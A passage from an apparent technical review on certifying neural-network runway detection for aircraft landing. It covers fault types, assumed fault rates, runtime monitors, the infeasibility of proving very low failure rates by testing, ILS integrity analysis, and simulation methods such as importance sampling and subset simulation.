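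The table applies these stages to a runway. A fault that distorts the runway's outline leaves a residual, but one that moves or replaces the whole outline consistently may leave none.

| Stage | Fault | Likely duration | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image intensity | Glare displaces one corner | Seconds, or the whole approach in low sun | Yes, if large enough |
| Image intensity | Motion blur shifts all corners equally | A few images | Little or none if the solver estimates attitude |
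| Feature location | The network places one corner on a taxiway | Until the view changes | Usually |
| Feature location | The network marks the end of the pavement instead of a displaced threshold | Whole approach | Small, unless another instrument supplies the attitude |
| Feature location | A painted or projected pattern imitates one corner | Whole approach | Usually |
| Feature location | A painted or projected pattern imitates a whole runway | Whole approach | None, if the proportions are right |
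| Association | The network finds a parallel runway | Whole approach | None, if the runways are the same size |
| Association | The database predates a change to one end of the runway | Until someone updates it | Same as for a displaced threshold |
| Association | The database misplaces the whole runway | Until someone corrects it | None, but guidance to the runway stays correct |
| Pose solving | The solver settles on a wrong pose | One image or longer | Sometimes almost none |

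A vision fault can be dangerous even when its residual is small. Some runways have a displaced threshold, painted some distance past the start of the pavement, and aircraft must land beyond it. Suppose that distance is 300 m, and the database gives the threshold but the network marks the corners of the pavement. With the long-lens camera and 3 km runway used earlier, and the aircraft on the glide path 2 km from the threshold, a solver that estimates attitude places the aircraft about 300 m too close. The guidance then shows the aircraft about 20 m above the glide path, and following it would lead the aircraft to land short of the threshold. The residual is only about 3.3 pixels, so with one-pixel noise and a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, the monitor would detect the fault less than 10% of the time. If another instrument supplied the exact attitude, the residual would be about 11 pixels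 and the monitor would almost always detect the fault.

Association faults include mixing up the corners of the correct runway. Four corners can be matched to the map in 24 ways, of which 23 are wrong. Three of these fit perfectly because a rectangle is symmetrical, but they put the aircraft at the opposite end of the runway or below the ground. Almost any other instrument would reveal the error. Mistaking a parallel runway for the correct one is much harder to detect because the false position is plausible.

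The solver can also fail when its inputs are perfect. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* simulates a camera viewing five points, with no noise and every point correctly matched. The solver converges to a wrong pose when it starts from a poor initial guess. The residual of such a pose can be nearly as small as the correct pose's. On an aircraft, an inertial system would usually supply a good initial guess, so this fault seems easier to prevent than the others.

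The review recommends monitoring every stage. For example, a simple test of the image's overall brightness would reveal overexposure that might not show up in the residual. The review also warns that removing suspected faults can make the position estimate worse. If 60% of the measurements share the same large bias, a rule that discards the minority will discard the good ones.

### Errors with no broken part

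Thys and colleagues classify vision failures by who must handle them. The manufacturer uses certification to address equipment failures, such as lens defects, processor faults and bits flipped by radiation, while the on-board monitor handles errors caused by the scene. This division assumes that the measurement is correct if neither the sensor nor the processing has failed.

A neural network violates that assumption. On a clear day, with every component working and nothing unusual in view, it may place a runway corner on a taxiway because of what it learned in training. The classification does not clearly cover this error, because it lists feature detection errors as equipment failures but the choice of a landmark outside the intended runway as an environmental failure.

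If neural errors count as equipment failures, they must fit within an allowance of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the navigation monitor is not responsible for catching them. Thys and colleagues suggest redundant equipment as one safeguard, but three cameras feeding copies of the same network would probably produce the same mistake. If neural errors count as environmental, the monitor must catch them and the assumed rate can be much higher. But that rate would change whenever engineers retrained the network, even if the environment stayed the same.

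*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies threats by the image. Some images come from outside the operating domain, for example from an aircraft far off the approach path. Others are within the domain but unlike the training data. Images in a third group resemble the training data, but the network still gets them wrong. The paper calls these in-distribution errors. A taxiway mistake in clear weather is an example. The researchers say the reasons for such errors can rarely be found.

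Satellite engineers avoid the problem by defining a fault by its size. Milner's *Bayesian Inference of GNSS Failures* quotes the GPS standard, which sets the limit at 4.42 times the accuracy figure that the satellite broadcasts. A Gaussian error would exceed that limit about once in 100,000 samples. A vision standard could similarly define a keypoint as faulty if its error exceeded a fixed multiple of the network's stated standard deviation. This seems the best option because it would count errors caused by the network itself, glare or worn paint, and the monitor has to catch all of them.

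The cause still matters for deciding which faults can occur together. Walter and colleagues define a satellite fault as one whose root cause can affect only a single satellite, and a constellation fault as one whose root cause can affect several at once. By these definitions, most vision faults resemble constellation faults, because all the keypoints come from one image and one network. ARAIM can compare one constellation with another, but a camera's position estimate has no equivalent check unless the aircraft carries other sensors.

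### Where the figure of 10⁻⁴ comes from

Several recent studies assume a vision fault probability of about 10⁻⁴, but none measured it. Thys and colleagues based their rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ per approach on a figure from *An Effective Integrity Monitoring Scheme for GNSS/INS/Vision Integration* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Jiang, Li and colleagues developed protection levels for applications such as self-driving cars and tested them on a road vehicle.

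*IM-GIV* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, explains the choice. It assumed fault probabilities of 10⁻⁴ for a visual measurement, 10⁻⁵ for a satellite and 10⁻³ for an inertial unit, based on the quality of the hardware, and cites earlier work on visual navigation in cities and on inertial faults in drones. Hardware quality is a poor guide to how often a network will misread a runway. The position bound contained the error in every test, but the experiment could not check the assumed visual fault probability because the researchers added the faults themselves, for example by shifting every visual measurement by 5 pixels for 20 seconds.

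The studies also apply the figure to different things. Tian and colleagues use it for a visual measurement, Bruvik and colleagues for a keypoint, and Thys and colleagues for a whole approach.

In *Integrity Analysis for Greedy Search Based Fault Exclusion*, Zhu, Meurer and Joerger (2023) consider a fault probability of 10⁻² per measurement realistic for a camera. This is also a judgement, but the few available flight results make 10⁻⁴ look optimistic for a network without extra checks. In the FAA and Daedalean tests, the system locked on to something outside the runway on two of about twenty approaches. In the simulated landings at Toulouse, the filter accepted the wrong runway on one of six. Both systems were prototypes and the samples are tiny, so these results cannot establish a fault rate for a finished product.

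### What changes if the rate is wrong

The fault rate determines how many faults the monitor may miss. The table uses the corrected version of Thys and colleagues' fault budget, 1.6×10⁻⁷ per approach. The last column gives the largest fault that a four-corner residual test might miss when attitude is unknown, calculated with their false-alarm allowance.

| Fault rate per approach | Faults the monitor may miss | Largest fault likely to escape |
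|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 in 62,500 | 8.2 standard deviations |
| 1.6×10⁻⁴ (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 7.1 standard deviations |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 625 | 7.0 standard deviations |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 6 | 5.0 standard deviations |

If engineers design the monitor for the assumed fault rate but the true rate is 10⁻², undetected faults occur on one approach in 100,000, which is fifty times the entire integrity budget of 2×10⁻⁷. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the system is safer than required but less available than it could be.

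For faults that leave a residual, designing for a fault rate of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁴ raises the fault term in the protection level by only about 17%, provided that the errors follow the Gaussian model and only one corner is wrong.

Faults that leave no residual are much harder to handle, because the residual test misses almost all of them. At the assumed fault rate, no more than one vision fault in 1,000 could be of this kind without exceeding the fault budget. If 1% of faults were detections of an identical parallel runway, their rate would be 1.6×10⁻⁶ per approach, ten times the budget. Another sensor or a different kind of check would have to detect them.

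Simultaneous faults also become a problem as the fault rate rises. If each of four corners has an independent 10⁻² probability of being wrong, the probability that three are wrong at once is about 4×10⁻⁶, twenty times the Category I budget. The monitor cannot protect against three wrong corners, even if another instrument supplies the attitude, so no finite protection level exists.

More measurements provide more redundancy but also more fault combinations to check. In Zhu, Meurer and Joerger's example, which has 30 measurements, a fault probability of 10⁻² for each and an integrity requirement of 10⁻⁷, the monitor must check for up to six simultaneous faults, or 768,211 combinations. If the fault probability were 10⁻⁴, it would need to check for at most two, or 465 combinations.

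The researchers study a faster method that repeatedly discards the measurement contributing most to the residual until the test passes. In a simulated drone landing with ten faulty measurements, it excluded measurements incorrectly in 28 of 10,000 runs. But calculating the protection level still requires searching through all the combinations.

### The satellite record as a comparison

The satellite priors rest on a long public record. The FAA's *2023 Q2 ARAIM Report* (2023) covers GPS from January 2008 to June 2023 and Galileo from January 2020, and considers fault rates and average fault duration, among other parameters. The GPS operator's commitment allows about three faults a year across the constellation, far more than the five in 11 years that Walter and colleagues counted. According to GPS World, range errors of tens of metres or more have occasionally occurred, and engineers need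 this history to check the assumption in most RAIM algorithms that satellites fail one at a time.

A similar record for runway keypoints would be harder to maintain. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, new constellations may have higher fault rates, which fall as they mature. A retrained network is in some ways like a new constellation, because it may correct old mistakes and introduce others. Engineers could run recorded images through the new version, which is impossible with satellites, but this would reveal errors only in scenes already recorded.

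Attackers who use painted or projected patterns choose the time and place, so a low average rate of past attacks is weak evidence of low risk on a particular approach. It would be safer to assume that such an attack will happen and check whether the system detects it, as GBAS engineers do with ionospheric anomalies.

### Monitors that examine the image and the network

Runtime monitors check for signs that the network's output may be wrong while the system is operating. Unlike the residual test, they do not depend on the corners disagreeing, so they might catch some faults that leave no residual. Dario and colleagues sort them into three types and built a simple example of each for runway detection:

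- An **operating-domain monitor** checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach cone.
- An **out-of-distribution monitor** measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- An **out-of-model-scope monitor** examines values inside the network. It records the ranges these took when the network was right about training images, and rejects detections that fall outside them.

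The researchers trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from *LARD* and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box with an IoU below 0.7, or added a false box. By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. Many of these errors would be small in navigation terms, and the count is per image, so the figure isn't comparable with a fault rate of 10⁻⁴.

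Dario and colleagues report both the errors caught and the correct images rejected as fractions of all test images. The table converts these fractions into detection and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
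| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Only the monitor inside the network clearly distinguished errors from correct detections. It achieved most of the improvement in the accepted images while rejecting far fewer images. Judging by their false-alarm rates, the operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than random rejection, which would catch errors and reject correct images at the same rate. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another because their combined gain is nearly the sum of the individual gains, but independent random rejections would also produce nearly additive gains.

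In a second experiment, the researchers added brightness, blur, fog and noise to the test images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with the strongest brightness change, so it caught all the errors. With the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. It also missed most errors under light and moderate frosted-glass blur. The monitor inside the network did badly when noise disrupted the values it relied on. Under the strongest noise, it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct detections.

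Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the availability is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones may be possible. But together these monitors missed 52% of errors, whereas Thys and colleagues' budget allows a monitor to miss one fault in 1,000.

The operating-domain monitor needs the aircraft's position from a GPS-like sensor. If the camera is a backup for satellite navigation, the monitor would lose that input in the same outage that made the camera necessary. The experiment also provides little evidence about parallel runways, since its operating domain excludes positions within the approach cones of two runways at once.

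## Whether testing can show failure rates of one in a billion

The fault rate of a runway network and the miss rate of its monitor are still guesses. A developer could avoid estimating these rates by testing the complete system on many approaches and counting how often it gives hazardously misleading information, but the number of approaches needed makes this difficult.

### The zero-failure test

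Suppose the system misleads the crew with probability p on each approach, independently of every other approach. The probability of n approaches without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the developer needs a test that a system with that failure rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

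n ≈ 3/p.

The rule gives the same sample sizes as conformal prediction at 95% confidence. The Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷ requires 15 million approaches without a failure, and the strictest ILS figure of 0.5×10⁻⁹ requires 6 billion. Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). At that rate, if every flight tested the system on landing, it would take nearly five months to reach 15 million approaches and 155 years to reach 6 billion.

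One failure during the Category I test raises the number of approaches required to 24 million, and two raise it to 31 million. A system that barely meets the limit will usually fail the test. Even a system with a true failure rate of half the limit has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 15 million approaches. To have a 90% chance of completing them without a failure, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

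Research datasets are tiny by comparison. Valentin and colleagues validated their 2025 network on 1,261 images. Even if it had made no dangerous errors and the images were independent, the rule would only support a failure rate below about one in 420 images. But the images came from a dataset with 32 runways. If dangerous errors depend mainly on the runway, the effective sample size is closer to 32, and the failure rate could be as high as 9%.

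### Video frames and retrained networks

Counting frames instead of approaches does not shorten the test, because frames from one approach tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between any two of m frames is ρ, they provide as much information about the failure rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 frames of a 150-second approach are worth 10.

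Counting frames instead of approaches would not help, even if the frames were independent. If a single bad frame were enough to mislead the crew, the limit per frame would be 2×10⁻⁷ divided by the 1,500 frames in an approach. Demonstrating that would take 22 billion frames, or the same 15 million approaches. Separate approaches can also be correlated. A hundred landings on one runway on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than a hundred spread over different airports and seasons.

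The count also applies to only one version of the network. If a failure occurs after 10 million approaches, the developer can leave the network unchanged and continue to 24 million, or retrain it and possibly start again from zero. Retraining can change millions of parameters, whereas a fix to conventional software may change only a few lines. Recorded approaches are a fair test of the new version only if the developer did not use them in the retraining.

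### The 1993 case against testing

Two papers from 1993 made this arithmetic into a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a single copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

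Debugging does not avoid this problem. Engineers sometimes fit a curve to the failure rate as they remove bugs, then extrapolate to estimate the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The figures for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

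Testing tends to reveal common bugs early and rare ones late, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give an example in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of only 3.6. A developer who repeatedly retrains a network on its own failures can expect a similar pattern, in which errors caused by worn markings would be corrected early while those caused by unusual combinations of light and pavement would remain.

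Littlewood and Strigini argue that a manufacturer could meet the target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour but could not know it had done so until after a great deal of service. Neither paper calls the target unattainable or absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

### How much a prior belief contributes

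Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first use a flat prior, which favours no rate over any other. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then

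t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Under a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ without failure. The same prior gives a 95% upper limit of 3/t₀ for the failure rate, which matches the zero-failure test.

A stronger prior changes the answer, but mostly because of what the assessor already believed. In one example, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Under one prior that leads the assessor to conclude that the system meets this requirement, the test raises the chance only from 46% to 50%.

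The effect of a test also depends on which failure rates the assessor considers possible. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vision system misleads the crew on one approach in 10 million, and thinks the only other possible rate is one in 10,000. After 50,000 approaches without a failure, the assessor should be 99.9% sure of the lower rate. If the other possible rate is one in a million, the same test raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.4%.

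A good development record gives limited support for a strong prior. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. "Success" means that the product achieved the required reliability, which few developers have ever demonstrated.

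### Conservative priors, earlier versions and gradual deployment

Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, reduces the risk of choosing a convenient prior. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. After n approaches without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the limit p is at least

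θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

If the assessor is 90% sure that the system is ten times better than required, reaching 95% confidence takes 0.83/p approaches, or 4.2 million for Category I. If the assessor is only 50% sure, it takes 16 million, slightly more than the ordinary test. The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%. By the formula for development records, that would take eight similar networks that had all proved ten times better than required.

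Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, not that it has a particular small failure rate. Such evidence could help with a monitor that runs a short, checkable calculation, but it cannot help much with a runway neural network, which everyone expects to make some errors.

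They also argue that the numerical limit of testing depends on the system and the evidence available, so it isn't fixed. Cheaper computing has made much larger simulated tests possible, but the main doubt may then be whether the test equipment judges the results correctly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

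The service record of an earlier version can also provide evidence. If the old network completed 15 million approaches without a failure, and engineers are 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can be about 86% confident that the new version meets the Category I limit. Comparing the two versions on recorded images could raise that confidence, because the new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the two disagree significantly. Counting disagreements doesn't require a record of the aircraft's true position, but showing that they are rare enough would still take millions of recorded approaches.

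The most practical way to collect so many approaches is to install the camera on airliners and record the network's estimates while the crew follows ILS or satellite guidance. If 5,000 aircraft each made four landings a day, they would complete 15 million landings in about two years, but 6 billion would take more than 800 years. The network would have to stay unchanged throughout, and engineers would have to investigate each serious disagreement to find out which system was wrong. The recordings also would not show how an aircraft steered by the network would respond to errors in the estimates.

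A regulator could then let the camera guide aircraft in good visibility before allowing its use in cloud. Littlewood and Strigini mention setting less stringent requirements for some systems early in their service life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone cannot settle.

### A Bayesian test for landing controllers

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies Bayesian testing to networks that control a simulated landing. A landing counts as safe if the position, speed, pitch and ground contact at touchdown are all within limits. The required rate of safe landings is 95%. Starting from a flat prior, the test approves a controller once the probability that it meets this requirement reaches 95%, and rejects it if the probability falls to 5%. Each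 controller gets between 30 and 100 simulated landings.

The test approved one of twelve controllers, rejected nine and left two undecided after 100 landings. One of the undecided controllers had a success rate of 95.7%, above the requirement, but the probability that its true rate met the requirement was only 57%. A raw success rate above the threshold therefore doesn't by itself show that a controller meets the requirement.

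The paper reports that the approved controller passed after 74 landings, which is hard to reconcile with the stated rule. Under that rule, a controller with no failures would pass after 58 landings, and one with a single failure would need 92. The reported final probability of 96.45% matches 99 successes in 100 landings.

The test allows one unsafe landing in 20, which is 250,000 times the Category I integrity risk, although the two figures measure different kinds of failure. With a flat prior and a limit of 2×10⁻⁷, the same rule would again require 15 million safe landings in a row. Jiang and Yang also assume that landings are independent and use a simplified two-dimensional model. They do not present the method as certification.

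### How ILS meets its figure

No one has tested an ILS on 6 billion landings either. ICAO says that engineers can only predict its integrity by analysing the design, because dangerous monitor failures are too rare to measure in a reasonable time. For some types of ILS, the guidance in Attachment C to Annex 10 calculates the probability of undetected false guidance as

P = (T₁ / α₁M₁) × (T₂ / α₂M₂).

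M₁ is the transmitter's average time between failures, and 1/α₁ is the fraction of those failures that produce a false signal, so α₁M₁ is the average time between dangerous transmitter failures. Dividing the interval between checks, T₁, by this time gives the approximate probability that a dangerous failure has occurred since the last check. The other bracket gives the corresponding probability for failures that leave the monitor unable to detect a false signal. If technicians check the monitor at least as often as the transmitter, each monitor check can count for both, and T₂ replaces T₁.

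Suppose the transmitter and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 hours on average, and one failure in ten is dangerous. With a check every 24 hours, each bracket is 24/100,000, or 2.4×10⁻⁴. Their product is 5.8×10⁻⁸, which meets the Level 2 limit of 10⁻⁷. With a check every two hours, each bracket is 2×10⁻⁵ and the product is 4×10⁻¹⁰, which meets the strictest limit of 0.5×10⁻⁹. Automatic checks can make intervals this short practical without interrupting the service.

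Operators can measure the inputs. At this rate, ten installations would have about nine transmitter failures in a year, which is enough to estimate M₁ roughly. Engineers then work out from the design which failures would be dangerous.

ICAO expects operators to confirm continuity in service, because outages are common enough to count. The minimum confidence level is 60%, and typical minimum evaluation periods are 1,600 hours for Level 2, 3,200 for Level 3 and 6,400 for Level 4. A new type of installation typically needs at least a year, to cover the seasons. An outage does not count if it was caused by a design fault that the operator has permanently corrected. Applying the same rule to a retrained neural network would be lenient.

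### Dividing the requirement for a vision system

The same factoring works for a camera with a monitor. If q is the probability of a vision fault on an approach and m is the probability that the monitor misses it, the risk is

P = q × m.

A developer can test each factor separately. The table applies the 3/p rule to both, assuming the network produces no faults on the test approaches and the monitor detects every fault presented to it. The middle row uses the corrected fault budget of Thys and colleagues.

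| Target per approach | Direct test | Fault rate to show | Approaches needed | Miss probability to show | Faults needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I, 2×10⁻⁷ | 15 million approaches | 4.5×10⁻⁴ | 6,700 | 4.5×10⁻⁴ | 6,700 |
| Category I, faults only, 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 19 million approaches | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 19,000 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Strictest ILS figure, 0.5×10⁻⁹ | 6 billion approaches | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 134,000 | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 134,000 |

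Testing the fault rate and the monitor's miss rate at 95% confidence each guarantees only 90% confidence in their product. Raising each to 97.5% restores the overall 95% and increases the sample each test needs by about a quarter. If the network produces faults, the developer can accept a higher fault rate and require more of the monitor. With one fault in every 100 approaches, the monitor could miss only one fault in 50,000 to meet the Category I figure, and demonstrating that would take 150,000 faults.

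A large flight-test programme could reach the Category I numbers, but only if engineers create the faults. If faults occur naturally on 4.5×10⁻⁴ of approaches, collecting 6,700 of them takes 15 million approaches, as many as the direct test. The whole saving therefore comes from injecting faults, and it is valid only if the monitor detects real faults at least as reliably as injected ones.

ILS engineers can also reduce the risk by checking the equipment more often, because a working transmitter becomes dangerous only when something fails. A neural network's tendency to misread certain images is present from the start, so inspecting the same network more often does not reduce it.

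### When the network and monitor fail together

The product q × m is correct if m is the miss probability for the faults the network produces. A miss probability measured on other faults, or averaged over all conditions, can replace it only if the monitor's failures are independent of the network's.

Difficult conditions can easily break that independence. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in conditions where the network and the monitor each have a 4% chance of failing, independently of each other, and neither ever fails otherwise. Averaged over all approaches, each has a failure probability of 4×10⁻⁴. Multiplying these averages gives 1.6×10⁻⁷, which is within the Category I limit. The true probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 1.6×10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times higher.

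Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams to do the same job. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli recount, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

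Testing can reveal strong dependence between the failures of different versions, but it cannot show that the failures are as independent as required. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, while two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no coincident failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

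Even a small doubt about independence can account for most of the calculated risk. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the equal split in the table is valid, but if it isn't, the monitor misses every fault. The overall risk is then 4.7×10⁻⁶, or 23 times the Category I limit.

A monitor that uses other sensors is more likely to be independent of the network than one that examines the same image. Developers can also test the monitor separately in conditions they know to be hard. In the example with 1% difficult approaches, the monitor would have to miss no more than one fault in 2,000 in the difficult conditions, and demonstrating that would take about 6,000 faults, all in those conditions.

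## Whether simulation and tail statistics can replace testing

Nobody can fly 15 million test approaches before a camera system enters service, but a computer could simulate them. Manufacturers of automatic landing systems already use simulation to show that an aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway, and they fly far fewer real landings to check the simulation.

### How regulators accept simulated landings

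EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, which contains European rules for low-visibility operations, requires this combination. Like the FAA, EASA allows a 10⁻⁶ probability of exceeding most touchdown limits across the expected range of conditions, and 10⁻⁵ when one variable, such as weight, is held at its worst permitted value. Flight-test programmes typically include 100 landings. If none exceeds a limit, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of only about 3% on the probability, so simulation has to cover the remaining factor of 30,000 to reach 10⁻⁶.

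The flight tests show whether the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one. The FAA asks applicants to compare recorded and simulated landings over time, and to try to test in the strongest steady winds used in the simulation. Such winds are hard to find. Boeing's *Extreme winds put 737-10 to the test* (2026) describes months of planning and searching for suitable winds to validate that aircraft's automatic landing. Both regulators can therefore accept four landings at 80% or more of the wind limit, which is 12 knots for a typical crosswind limit of 15 knots.

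The FAA also limits how far simulation can extend flight test results. If an applicant makes 10 to 15 successful landings at an airport 5,000 ft above sea level, simulation can extend the approval to 8,000 ft. The permitted extension shrinks at higher airports and is zero at 11,000 ft.

Very small probabilities sometimes rest on few simulation runs. *A Civilian Aircraft Landing Challenge* (Biannic and Boada-Bauxell, 2016) sets a public design problem on behalf of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Entrants simulate 2,000 landings with random turbulence, weight, runway slope and other conditions, then fit a Gaussian to each of six measurements, such as sink rate, and read the probabilities from the fitted curves. Without the curves, 2,000 landings with no exceedance would support a probability of about 1.5×10⁻³. The benchmark requires 10⁻⁶ for most limits and 10⁻⁸ for bank angle,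 so the remaining factors of 1,500 and 150,000 depend on the Gaussian assumption.

The precedent covers how an aircraft responds to guidance errors, but it takes the errors as an input. In the ONERA benchmark, the localizer's displacement is Gaussian and never exceeds 5 microamps, or 3.5 m at the threshold. For GBAS, the FAA provides a complete error model. No such model exists for a runway network, so the simulator would have to render camera images and run the network on them to produce the errors.

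Running a network on millions of simulated approaches is computationally feasible. At the 24 milliseconds per image that Klushyn and colleagues measured, a network would take 36 seconds to process the 1,500 images of an approach. A thousand processors could get through 15 million approaches in about a week, plus the time needed to render the images. The 6 billion approaches needed for the strictest ILS figure would take the same processors nearly seven years, so more efficient sampling would help.

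### Importance sampling

Plain random sampling spends most of its runs on approaches where nothing goes wrong. **Importance sampling** draws difficult conditions more often than they occur in service, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability density of conditions x in service and q(x) is the density used for sampling, the estimated failure probability from N runs is

P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

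where I is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. A failure in conditions that the tester sampled 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose x is the brightness of the scene, measured in standard deviations from its average, and the system misleads the crew whenever x exceeds 5. If brightness is Gaussian, the true probability is 2.9×10⁻⁷. The tester samples from a Gaussian centred on 5, so about half of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of exp(12.5 − 5x). Four runs might give x values of 4.2, 4.7, 5.3 and 6.1. The last two fail, with weights of 8.3×10⁻⁷ and 1.5×10⁻⁸. Dividing their sum by four gives an estimate of 2.1×10⁻⁷. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 8% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 600 million runs to be as precise.

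This efficiency depends on knowing where the failures are. If the system also failed in very dim scenes, with x below −4.5, the true probability would be 3.7×10⁻⁶, 13 times higher. The 1,000 runs would almost certainly include none of these scenes, and the estimate would still appear accurate to 8%.

*Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing*, by Ouellette, applies importance sampling to NASA's X-59 supersonic research aircraft. The landing simulation has 130 uncertain parameters, and nobody knew in advance which extremes were dangerous, so Ouellette sampled both ends of each symmetric distribution more heavily. With 2,000 runs, plain sampling works down to a probability of about 1.5×10⁻³, whereas the weighted runs were best suited to events near 10⁻⁶, according to a rule of thumb based on the spread of the weights. Ouellette also warns that sampling too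 far towards the extremes can greatly underestimate the failure probability, because too few samples fall near the edge of the failure region.

### Subset simulation

**Subset simulation** finds its own way towards the failures. It expresses a rare event as the last in a series of increasingly severe events, each of which is fairly common among cases that have reached the one before:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

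Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System for a General Aviation*, aircraft, used it to study the crab angle at touchdown, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. Their method works as follows:

1. Simulate 500 landings with ordinary random conditions and find the angle that the worst 10% exceed.
2. Starting from those 50 landings, make small random changes to the wind, gusts and other inputs. Keep new cases that exceed the same angle, accepting them in proportion to how likely their conditions are.
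3. Once there are 500 such cases, find the angle that the worst 10% of them exceed, and repeat.

After six levels, the probability was 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶, and the corresponding crab angle was 2.5°, half the permitted 5°. The standard error of the probability was about 35%. Six levels take about 3,000 simulated landings, and plain sampling would need about 8 million for the same precision. However, the researchers cut off the wind distribution at 5 knots for this evaluation, so the result does not apply to stronger winds. Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues later applied the method to a DA42 research aircraft, with models of its sensors and navigation system, in *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems* (2022).

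Subset simulation works well when a failure develops gradually, such as when the crab angle grows. A network's position error may grow gradually as haze thickens, but it can also jump by 300 m when the network switches to a parallel runway. The scenes that cause such a jump may look nothing like those that cause errors of 5 or 8 m. In that case, the search could keep moving to scenes with thicker haze, down to a probability of 10⁻⁷, without finding the error caused by the parallel runway.

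### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that locates a runway's corners and bounding box. They rendered images in the X-Plane flight simulator for different distances and glide slope angles, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

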